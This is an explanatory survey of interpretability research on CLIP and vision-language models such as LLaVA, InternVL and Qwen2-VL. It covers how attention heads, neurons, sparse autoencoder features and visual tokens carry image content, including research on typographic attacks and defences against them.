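One picture isn't enough to name a head, since head A might output (0.7, 0.1) for every picture. The researchers' algorithm, TextSpan, looks for the descriptions along which a head's output varies most between pictures. Say head A outputs (0.7, 0.1) for the red triangle, (0.1, 0.1) for a grey one and (−0.5, 0.1) for a blue circle. The variance is 0.24 along "a red object", 0 along "a triangle" and 0.15 along a third phrase, "a ripe tomato", whose vector is (0.8, 0.6). TextSpan picks "a red object" and then removes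 that direction from the head's outputs and from all the remaining phrases. This leaves (0, 0.6) for "a ripe tomato". Head A doesn't vary along that direction, so the algorithm won't choose the phrase just because tomatoes are red. TextSpan repeats these steps until it has the required number of descriptions.

In the same example, mean ablation replaces head A's output for the red triangle with its average output over the three pictures, (0.1, 0.1). This lowers the score for "a red object" from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the score for "a triangle" at 0.8.

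### What the heads contribute

In CLIP's image encoder, nearly all the direct contributions that affect accuracy come from late attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of every MLP with its average, the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L, a 24-layer CLIP transformer, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging the direct contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but averaging those four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

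The researchers then ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in those four layers, using a pool of 3,498 descriptions from ChatGPT. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads' lists were mostly colours, textures, numbers of objects, places or single letters. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to the description "Photo taken in Paris, France".

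To test how much the descriptions capture, the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along its 60 descriptions and replaced everything else in the model with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Descriptions from ChatGPT did better than the same number of common words or random directions, so the wording matters.

Not all the heads have a clear role. The top five descriptions for one include wood carving, a picture taken in Spain, a preschool teacher and a breeze. That head may have several roles, it may work only in combination with other heads, or the pool of descriptions may have lacked the right one. TextSpan can return only what is in its pool, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they noticed during their work, such as colours and letters. The labels for the colour and letter heads are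 probably right, but the added examples made those properties easier to find than ones nobody had thought of.

A better test of a label is whether it predicts the effect of removing the head. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify a waterbird shown on land. The researchers labelled the heads by hand and replaced the output of each head that handled places with its average. For ViT-L, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. They also removed ten random heads in each of five trials, and the best trial reached 57.7%, so the labels account for about 15 of the 25 points gained. On the smaller and larger models they tested, the advantage over random heads was about five and six points respectively.

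### Following a neuron through later heads

Removing the MLPs' direct contributions has little effect, but this doesn't show that the MLPs are unimportant. An MLP neuron can also add information at a patch, which a later head then moves to the class token. The decomposition counts this information as part of the head's contribution.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow this route. When neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has the activation $p_i$ at position $i$, it adds $p_i w_n$ to the residual stream there, where $w_n$ is the neuron's column of output weights. A later head multiplies whatever is at that position by its attention weight and by $W_{OV}$, and $P$ does the rest. Summing over later layers, heads and positions gives the neuron's second-order effect on picture $I$:

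$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\;\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{OV}^{\ell',h}\,w_n\big).$$

The first bracket depends on the picture, while the second depends only on the weights. A researcher with the weights can therefore compute in advance the direction in which each later head would pass on the neuron's output, and needs the picture only to calculate how much each head passes on.

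In a 12-layer CLIP, layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects. Each neuron mattered for under 2% of pictures. A neuron could push the image vector in a different direction for every picture, because different heads may pick up its output, but replacing each neuron's effect with a single direction of varying strength barely changed ImageNet classification accuracy. In layer 9, these single directions explained only 48.2% of the variance. The rest may not be noise, but ImageNet classification doesn't depend much on it.

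An alternative is to ablate the neurons and let the rest of the model run. When the researchers ablated all the neurons in layer 9, accuracy was still 52.3%. When they removed only the neurons' second-order effects and kept everything else unchanged, it was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated neurons. Removing only the second-order effects is therefore a better way to measure what the neurons normally contribute, though full ablation better predicts how CLIP would perform without them.

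Each neuron now has a direction in caption space, so a sparse sum of text vectors can describe it. One neuron's list includes falling snowflakes, "frost" and "advent", and another's includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, "yacht" and "cabriolet". With 128 descriptions per neuron, accuracy approached that of the original model. Many neurons combined unrelated things, such as ships and cars. Goh and colleagues found 76% of neurons interpretable, but the two results aren't really comparable because they sampled a convolutional network near its output and judged by eye.

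The researchers used these mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. If a neuron pushes CLIP towards "deer" and also responds to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to answer "deer". To test this, they had a language model write scenes from words for such objects, generated the pictures with a diffusion model, and removed by hand those with the wrong animal. On average 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they chose neurons at random and 6.3 when they derived the words from ordinary ablation. For four other pairs of categories, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 out of 100. These rates are low for an attack but well above chance, which would not be expected if the account of the neurons were wrong.

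The formula treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any neuron that works by changing where a later head attends, an omission that matters for written words.

### The heads that carry written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the route that written words take to the class token. They overlaid a false label at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 categories, and trained two probes at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half of the model and then rose suddenly, reaching above 99% at the last layer in every model they tested. Attention layers raised the probes' accuracy and MLPs tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the route among the attention heads.

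They scored each head by the share of the class token's attention that went to patches containing text, using 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom centre. A few heads in the second half of the model scored far above the rest. Because the words were always in the same place, a head could also score high by attending to the bottom of the picture. To address this, they went through the heads in order of score, set each one's contribution to the class token to zero, and kept it ablated only if accuracy on pictures with false labels improved. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by 1 percentage point or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

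The table below gives the results for five sizes of OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP models with public weights. The last column gives the accuracy of a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and blurs them before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads ablated | Ordinary pictures, before and after (%) | Pictures with a false label, before and after (%) | False label blurred instead (%) |
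|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

Larger models weren't reliably less susceptible to the false labels. ViT-G did no better on them than ViT-B, although it was much better on ordinary pictures.

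Setting the heads to zero hardly changed ordinary accuracy but, as expected, made the models worse at reading. On a test of choosing the right word from a short list, ViT-L scored 35.5%, about 30 points lower than before. The ablation also helped with real handwriting, raising ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on 1,000 pictures of objects with false labels on sticky notes.

Hufe and colleagues also changed the heads' attention without removing them. These heads seem to attend more to the class token itself when a picture contains no text, which leaves them with little to pass on. Forcing more attention onto the class token weakened the attack, and forcing it onto the patches strengthened it. In ViT-B, pictures with an added label could be separated fairly well from pictures without one by the total attention the highest-scoring head gave to patches (0.887 on a scale where 0.5 is chance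 and 1 is perfect). Some ordinary pictures also got high values, and these contained watermarks or copyright tags. A trained probe separated the two sets perfectly, but only because it had learned what the artificial labels looked like, and it classified many pictures with real text as having none. The head was therefore the better text detector despite its lower score.

Together with the earlier neurons, this gives a reasonable account of the iPod error. Text is in the patches from the start, and a small set of heads in the second half of the model copies its content to the class token, where it arrives in the same form as evidence from objects. The account is incomplete, because with those heads ablated, ViT-L still scores lower on labelled pictures (72.2%) than on ordinary ones (79.5%). Labels may cause some of that gap by covering part of the object, since ViT-L scores only 75.1% even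 when the text is blurred. The rest presumably comes from text information that travels through heads the procedure didn't ablate.

Ablation is a weaker defence than blurring in all five models, but it adds no computation at run time and doesn't alter the image. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, false labels reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablation raised it to 81.4%. Hufe and colleagues say that nobody can design attacks specifically against the ablated models, because typographic attacks can't use gradients. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

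The defence also protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA and IP-Adapters also use the patch vectors, which still contain the text. A LLaVA built on an ablated CLIP might therefore read a false label just as well as one built on the original CLIP.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Heads and neurons are both imperfect units of explanation, since a head can have several roles and a neuron can respond to both ships and cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to separate such mixtures with SAEs. The researchers trained them on activations from the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L, mostly at the class token. Their SAEs limit the number of active features to about 20 per vector, rather than penalising feature strength. The Matryoshka variant arranges features in nested groups of increasing size, each of which must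 reconstruct the activation on its own, so broad features tend to come first. How best to enforce sparsity is still an open question, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) proposes additional regularisers for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

To compare features without inspecting thousands by hand, the paper introduces a monosemanticity score. For every pair of pictures, a separate vision model called DINOv2 measures their similarity $s_{nm}$. The product of the feature's two activations, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives a weight $r_{nm}$. The score is the weighted average

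$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} r_{nm}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} r_{nm}}.$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs. With that denominator, a feature that rarely fires could never score near 1, yet the reported scores reach 1.

Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 for two images of parrots and 0.2 for an image of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler image. The score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 1.4, or about 0.67. If the feature fired equally for all three images, the score would be about 0.37.

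In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of pictures was more focused on a single thing. The majority choice matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 93.5% when their scores were far apart.

At layer 22, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with no more units than the layer scored 0.66, or 0.83 with the Matryoshka variant, and SAEs 64 times as wide contained features that scored 1.00. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage because the original "neurons" are only coordinates of the residual stream. Their values are also rarely near the bottom of their range, so after rescaling almost every picture counts towards the average. The best score also tends to rise with width because there are more features to choose from, and a feature that fires for two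 nearly identical photographs scores close to 1 without representing anything of interest. The user study is better evidence that the score is meaningful, but it tests the score rather than the SAEs.

Steering is a more direct test. The researchers inserted an SAE between CLIP and LLaVA's adapter, set one feature to a chosen value at every patch, and passed the reconstructed vectors on to the language model. They report that this could insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language model or the question. For a VLM, this is more useful than changing the class token because it acts on the vectors that LLaVA receives.

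### Different features after retraining

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested five ways of learning features on four vision models and found that SAE features were often unstable, in that minor changes to the dataset could change them significantly. If these features are the concepts CLIP uses, a second SAE trained on nearly the same pictures should learn nearly the same ones. Older dictionary learning methods, which also rewrite each vector as a combination of learned directions, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well.

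This instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to list what CLIP represents, because the list depends on chance differences between training runs. It doesn't matter for steering LLaVA, which only requires one feature that works, even if another SAE wouldn't have found it. The monosemanticity score doesn't measure stability, so two SAEs can both score well and still yield different concepts.

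The proposed remedy restricts where features can point. In an ordinary SAE, each feature's output direction can be any vector at all, and many different sets of vectors may reconstruct the data about equally well. An archetypal SAE requires each direction $d_k$ to be a weighted average of real activations $a_j$:

$$d_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j,\qquad w_{kj}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_{kj}=1.$$

Every feature stays within the convex hull of the data, which is the region that the data covers. With only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a feature could be (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, 1) or (−1, 0). The constraint applies only to the decoder, so researchers can add it to most existing types of SAE, and *Archetypal SAE* reports that it reduces the instability.

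The drawback is that the SAE may be unable to learn some true features. If wheels never appeared in the data without a car, every average of real activations that contained "wheel" would also contain some "car", and the SAE would learn the same mixture each time it was trained.

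## How image content reaches the answer in LLaVA and similar models

When LLaVA receives a picture of a dog, the information that it's a dog could be in the few visual tokens that cover the animal, or elsewhere, because CLIP's layers mix information between patches. In some vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, a few background patches end up with unusually long vectors that seem to encode properties of the whole picture. Researchers call these register tokens, and a language model might rely mainly on them.

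### Replacing the tokens that cover an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They chose photographs from COCO, a large dataset with labelled objects, in which the target object covered about 2–4% of the picture. To exclude cases where the model's answer might come from the background, they kept only photographs in which the model named the object in the original but not after noise covered it. They then replaced selected visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other pictures. This average has roughly the usual norm of a visual token, which is much larger than that of a word embedding.

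The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong. The gradient method estimates how much each token raised the score of "Yes" on questions about whether the object was present.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture (%) | "Is there a …?" (%) | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those covering the object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
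| The same plus their neighbours (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Those with the highest gradient scores (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

So the information is mostly in and around the object's own patches, and the register tokens hardly matter for this task. The large effect of the neighbouring patches suggests that some of the information spreads beyond the object's edge.

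The first two columns may be based on far fewer than the 4,318 pictures that passed the filters. Apart from the random row, every figure in those columns is a multiple of 1/39, as it would be with a sample of 39 pictures. Replacements had the same pattern of effects in LLaVA-Phi, a smaller related model, where replacing the object and its neighbours changed between 83% and 96% of correct answers.

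Locating a dog in a picture may require different information from naming it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the replacement for both tasks in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They used two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, plus InternVL-3.5 8B, a newer model that receives a thumbnail of the whole picture alongside high-resolution tiles. The models had to list the objects in the picture for the naming task and give the coordinates of a box for the locating task. They scored the boxes by their overlap with the true box, averaging the success rate over three overlap thresholds.

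| Model | Naming, before and after (%) | Locating, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.1 → 19.4 | 35.3 → 5.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.3 → 31.4 | 47.0 → 7.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 83.3 → 33.2 | 72.6 → 11.3 |

Replacing the object's tokens lowered the score for locating it by around 84% in all three models, and the score for naming it by 52% to 67%. Replacing a similar number of random tokens lowered scores by about two points at most. Replacing only the tokens inside the object, and leaving its outermost ring, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by less than four points on either task. The ring alone therefore holds nearly enough information to name and locate the object.

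They also shuffled the tokens within the object, so that a dog's ear might sit where its paw had been. The 7B model's score for locating the object stayed at 35.3%, and the 13B model's fell by under two points. In another test they copied random object tokens into the surrounding area, and the predicted boxes grew to match. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model's output depends on the area the object's tokens cover and depends little on how they are arranged within it.

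This fits LLaVA well but InternVL only partly, since the same shuffle cut InternVL's locating score from 72.6% to 37.7%. Shuffling all the image tokens ruined locating in every model, as expected, but barely changed naming, which improved slightly in LLaVA.

### Reading visual tokens as words

These experiments show where the information is, but not what form it takes. To find out, researchers can apply the logit lens to the visual tokens. At position $i$ and layer $\ell$, it uses the unembedding rows $\mathbf{w}_t$ to score every vocabulary entry $t$,

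$$z_{i,t}^{\ell}=\mathbf{w}_t^{\top}h_i^{\ell},$$

and returns the entry with the highest score. It needs no training, only the weights and the hidden states.

Neo and colleagues found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5's later layers often decoded to text describing their patch. Tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "swe" and "diam", presumably the starts of "sweater" and "diamond". The researchers hadn't expected this, because training never required LLaVA to predict anything at the image positions. Across 170 pictures with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the exact name of its category, using the best layer for each picture. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

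These percentages are low partly because the test is strict. For example, it counts "diam" as a miss on a sweater. The lens can also miss content because it compares every layer with the output vocabulary, and a middle layer may represent a dog along a different direction from the one that makes the model print "dog". It can also return the word likely to come next instead of the content of the patch. On a picture of printed text, a token covering "couch" gave "potato". The lens can return only single vocabulary entries, many of which are fragments of words.

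A further reason comes from *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), which found that image patches in late layers often decoded as commas, "a" or "in". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hidden state is (2, 5), the row for "bench" is (1, 0) and the row for the comma is (0, 1). The comma scores 5 and "bench" scores 2, so the lens returns the comma. If the 5 comes from a component that all the visual tokens share with ordinary text, removing it leaves (2, 0) and the lens returns "bench". Removing such a shared component from real hidden states made the patches decode as words like "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

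### Comparing visual tokens with words in sentences

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares visual tokens with words in context instead of with the vocabulary. The researchers ran nearly three million short descriptions of image regions through the language model and stored the vectors for their words at eight layers. LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token and returns their words, along with the descriptions that contain them. A patch on a clock tower might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from any stored layer, so a visual token at an early layer can match a word vector from a middle layer.

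GPT-5 classified a visual token as interpretable if at least one of its top five words related to the patch or the rest of the picture. Its labels agreed with human judgements in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers tested, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, against 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input embeddings. The 24% here and the earlier 23.7% measure different things.

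In nine of the VLMs, Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter between an existing image encoder and an existing language model. The table gives averages over layers for four of these nine: the three with the lowest logit-lens scores and the one with the highest. The tuned lens applies a learned correction for each layer, then the logit lens.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) | LatentLens (%) |
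|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The gap is widest in the early layers, where fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable with the logit lens in all nine models, although that share rose to 60–80% near the end of the OLMo models. With LatentLens, about 60–85% were interpretable at nearly every layer. Results for finished VLMs varied more, with 86% for Molmo-7B-D, 55–62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

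LatentLens has an advantage in this comparison because its stored sentences all describe pictures, so even a poor match is more likely to suit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry is. This probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, since LatentLens made just 12% of tokens interpretable when the adapter had barely started training.

Krojer and colleagues' results suggest that part of the refinement Neo and colleagues inferred may just be the logit lens working better near the output. Neo and colleagues saw the logit lens work better in later layers and took this as a sign that the language model gradually refines visual tokens towards words. LatentLens finds word-like content already at the input, where visual tokens are most similar to the language model's middle-layer representations of words, often from layer 8 or 16. In the nine models with a frozen language model, the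 visual tokens also changed little until the middle layers. The logit lens is unlikely to explain all of the apparent refinement, though, because visual tokens changed a great deal in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers had trained the language model on images too.

The resemblance to words depends on the adapter's training task. When the researchers trained an adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the interpretable share fell by 34 points, and what remained was mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". They haven't tested whether the content found with LatentLens affects a model's answers.

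### Blocking the route to the answer

Researchers can find out when the language model uses the object's tokens by stopping other positions from attending to them. An attention head turns scores into weights with a softmax, so setting a score to minus infinity gives that position a weight of zero. Neo and colleagues did this in all the heads of about ten neighbouring layers at a time, on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?". Blocking attention from the last position, where the answer appears, to the object's tokens and their neighbours had no effect in layers 1–10 and reduced performance by 18% in layers 15–24. Blocking attention to the rest of the image instead reduced performance by 12% in layers 1–10 and by at most 4% in later layers, which suggests that the model uses the context first.

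Basu and colleagues had earlier suggested that VLMs summarise the picture in the last row of visual tokens. Here, blocking all attention to that row from the rest of the picture changed nothing, so LLaVA doesn't need such a summary to name objects.

However, blocking the object and its neighbours at every layer still left 67% of the performance. Much of the information must therefore take another route, perhaps through the words of the question. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked that route as well by stopping every position after the picture from attending to the object. In LLaVA, blocking the early to middle layers did the most damage, and blocking later layers hardly mattered. This would make sense if the information moves first to the words of the question and from there to the last position, although the two studies used different tasks. In InternVL, blocking the middle to later layers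 did the most damage, so the timing differs between models.

### The heads that name and locate

Attention maps suggest that only some heads carry image content to the answer. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a few heads consistently attend to the region a phrase refers to, across different images. Combining their maps gives a box or outline for the object without further training. A head's overall attention to the image is a less reliable guide to its role. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, heads in the first layer attend strongly to the image, but *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found no such pattern in two other VLMs, Shikra and MiniGPT-4.

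A head can attend to the right place without affecting the answer, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues used activation patching. They used a separate model to paint over the object in a copy of each of 50 pictures. They then ran the model under study on the copy, replaced one head's output at the prompt positions with its output on the original, and measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. The head's mediation fraction is the share of the perplexity gap between the original and the copy that this replacement closes.

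Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The heads that mattered were mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL, and locating depended on fewer heads than naming did. The two tasks shared only two of their ten highest-scoring heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

The researchers call the two sets "largely distinct". That's fair for the top ten heads but less so for the top 50, of which 20 were shared in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With about a thousand heads in that model, chance would give two or three. When the researchers removed heads in order of their scores, removing the naming heads badly damaged locating, while removing heads with scores near zero did little harm. They infer that the model identifies an object before it works out the object's extent. This is plausible, though naming heads could also support locating in a way that doesn't require the model to finish identifying the object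 first.

### Errors despite the right information

When a VLM gets a question about a picture wrong, the visual tokens may lack the necessary information, or the language model may fail to use what they contain. The first kind of error calls for a better image encoder, and the second for changes to how the language model finds and uses the information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models to choose the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs from a list of possible answers.

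The VELens probe uses the logit lens but only compares candidate answers with one another. If "red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours at a visual token, that token scores 0.9 for red. VELens averages these scores over the object's tokens at each layer, and a small classifier combines the layers to decide whether the evidence for red is present. This avoids much of the problem with commas, because a comma that ranks above every colour doesn't change the scores. A separate probe checks for evidence of the object. The visual tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so anything the colour probe finds in them comes from the picture.

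The probes found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived bounds on the true share $\mu$ of errors in which the information was present:

$$1-\frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)}.$$

All probabilities are over the model's errors. $M=1$ means the probes find the evidence, $X_-$ is the same picture with noise over the object, and $X_+$ is the picture with everything except the object blurred. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

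For LLaVA, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The lower bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions. If the probes detect absence at least that reliably when the information is missing, then it is missing in at most 15.6/69.3, or 22.5%, of the errors. The upper bound is much less useful. In the comparison the researchers describe, blurring the surroundings raised the detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which would put the bound at about 97%.

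The 77.5% lower bound isn't guaranteed, because it depends on that assumption, which Veikherman and colleagues can't check directly. The assumption would fail if the probes often found evidence that wasn't there. For example, a token that encodes "banana" might rank "yellow" highly without containing any information about colour. The bound also depends on the noise level. The researchers covered objects with 30% noise, a reasonable choice that leaves them recognisable. On the detection rates they report, 90% noise would have raised LLaVA's lower bound to about 85%, while very light noise would have brought it close to zero.

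Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the model. The researchers merged similar labels to shorten the answer lists, which turned "octagonal" into "triangular". A model that called an octagonal sign "round" would therefore be marked wrong, but a better encoder would be unlikely to fix this. VELens also receives the object's location from the dataset, whereas the model has to find the object and, when there are several, match the colour to the right one. "Unused" information therefore includes information that the model never located.

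As a further check, the researchers multiplied the attention that question tokens paid to the object by about seven, before renormalising, in every head and layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors, which supports the distinction between the two kinds. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. About three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained, so either correcting them takes more than extra attention to the object, or the evidence was not in a form that the language model could use.

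## How Qwen2-VL keeps track of which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two apart, a model has to represent which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem. VLMs do badly on several easy-looking tasks that seem to depend on binding, such as counting objects.

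Feng and Steinhardt found that text-only language models link a thing to its attribute by adding matching marker vectors to the words for both. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for a similar mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba whose language model has 28 layers. They concluded that the model marks each object with a position ID, a vector that represents the object's place in the picture, such as the top left, regardless of what the object is.

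In the main task, the model completes a caption that leaves out one object. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a", and the correct next word is "blue".

The researchers first compared the model's hidden states at the last word of the prompt, using pictures of six objects. In layers 19 and 20, the states grouped by the missing object's position, regardless of its colour and shape. In layers 23 to 27, they grouped by its colour and shape. This suggests that the model first determines the missing object's position and then retrieves its colour and shape. The researchers tested this with activation patching.

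### Separating "where" from "what"

Assouel and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last word of the prompt, with that head's output on a second picture. They used two kinds of second picture, chosen so that a head carrying a position would respond differently from one carrying a colour. The table shows both kinds for the example, with the same prompt throughout.

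| Picture | Left | Right | Position of the missing object | Its colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Red square | Blue circle | Right | Blue |
| Objects swapped | Blue circle | Red square | Left | Blue |
| Missing object changed | Red square | Green triangle | Right | Green |

If a head carries the position of the missing object, its output on the swapped picture encodes "left". Patching that output into the original run makes later heads attend to the left of the original picture, where the red square is, so the model answers "red". A head that carries the colour encodes "blue" on both pictures, so patching its output doesn't change the answer.

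The pattern reverses when the object changes. The position is "right" in both pictures, so patching a position head has no effect, but patching a colour head makes the model answer "green".

The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the predicted answer:

$$s=\big(M(c^*)[a^*]-M(c^*)[a]\big)-\big(M(c)[a^*]-M(c)[a]\big).$$

$M(c)[a]$ is the logit of answer $a$ in the original run, $c^*$ is the same run with the patch, $a$ is the original answer and $a^*$ is the predicted one. Suppose that in the original run "blue" ($a$) has a logit of 9 and "red" ($a^*$) has a logit of 5. If patching a head with its output on the swapped picture changes these to 6 and 8, the score is (8 − 6) − (5 − 9) = 6. The score is an unnormalised difference in logits, so a 6 in one model doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another.

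Averaging over 50 examples per condition, the researchers used the swapped pictures to identify what they call position ID heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, and the changed objects to identify feature retrieval heads, mainly in layers 21 to 27. The heads' attention patterns fit these roles. Position ID heads attended mostly to the caption's words for the previous object, which would help the model avoid describing the same object twice. Feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the image patches of the object about to be described.

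### Swapping positions in the keys

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, exchanging the IDs of two objects should make the heads fetch the wrong colour. An attention head compares a query vector from the position that receives information with a key vector at each position it could copy from, and copies most from the best matches. The researchers therefore edited the keys of the image patches. They first measured the average difference between the keys at places $A$ and $B$ over many pictures $x$, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's:

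$$D_{A\to B}^{\ell}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[x_B^{\ell}-x_A^{\ell}\big],\qquad K_{A'}^{\ell}=K_A^{\ell}+D_{A\to B}^{\ell},\qquad K_{B'}^{\ell}=K_B^{\ell}-D_{A\to B}^{\ell}.$$

In layer $\ell$, $x_A^{\ell}$ is the mean key over the patches at place $A$ in picture $x$, and $K_A^{\ell}$ contains the keys of the patches at $A$ in the picture being edited.

For example, let the first number of each key encode position and the second encode content. A square on the left has the key (1, 0.3) and a circle on the right has (−1, 0.5). Objects appear in every position across the pictures, so content averages out and $D$ is (−2, 0). After the edit, the square's key is (−1, 0.3) and the circle's is (1, 0.5). A query of (2, 0), which matches keys that encode the left position, now matches the circle. The edit changes only the keys, so the head copies the circle's real colour.

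The prompt for this test was "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". Swapping the keys in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap worked far less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. This is strong evidence for position IDs in these pictures, since an average difference between places contains little about any particular colour or shape. Every picture had four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own shape and colour, so the result may not hold in a crowded photograph.

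### Other models and more realistic pictures

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* by Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), an expanded version of the work, covers seven VLMs from the Qwen and LLaVA families and divides the process into three stages. In Qwen2-VL, ID retrieval heads in layers 12 to 16 retrieve the position of an object that the caption mentions. ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, which correspond to the position ID heads in the earlier version, then select the position of the object to describe next. Feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27 retrieve that object's colour and shape.

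Assouel and colleagues repeated the key swap before the step at which the model rotates each key according to its token's position. The swap was highly effective in all six models they tested, so the keys carry position information beyond what the rotation adds. This shows that the signal can redirect the model, but they added twice the measured difference, so the model may normally rely on the signal less.

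They also edited the IDs in computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals on realistic backgrounds. The edit switched the answer to the other animal more than 79% of the time, in every model and at every stage. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many combinations of edit strength and number of heads and reported the best one in each case.

The IDs reflect more than an object's coordinates in the picture. In one test, the researchers kept the same object at the centre of the picture and placed a two-by-two group of objects around it in four different ways. In the Qwen models, the hidden states depended more on the object's place within the group than on its place in the picture. This difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

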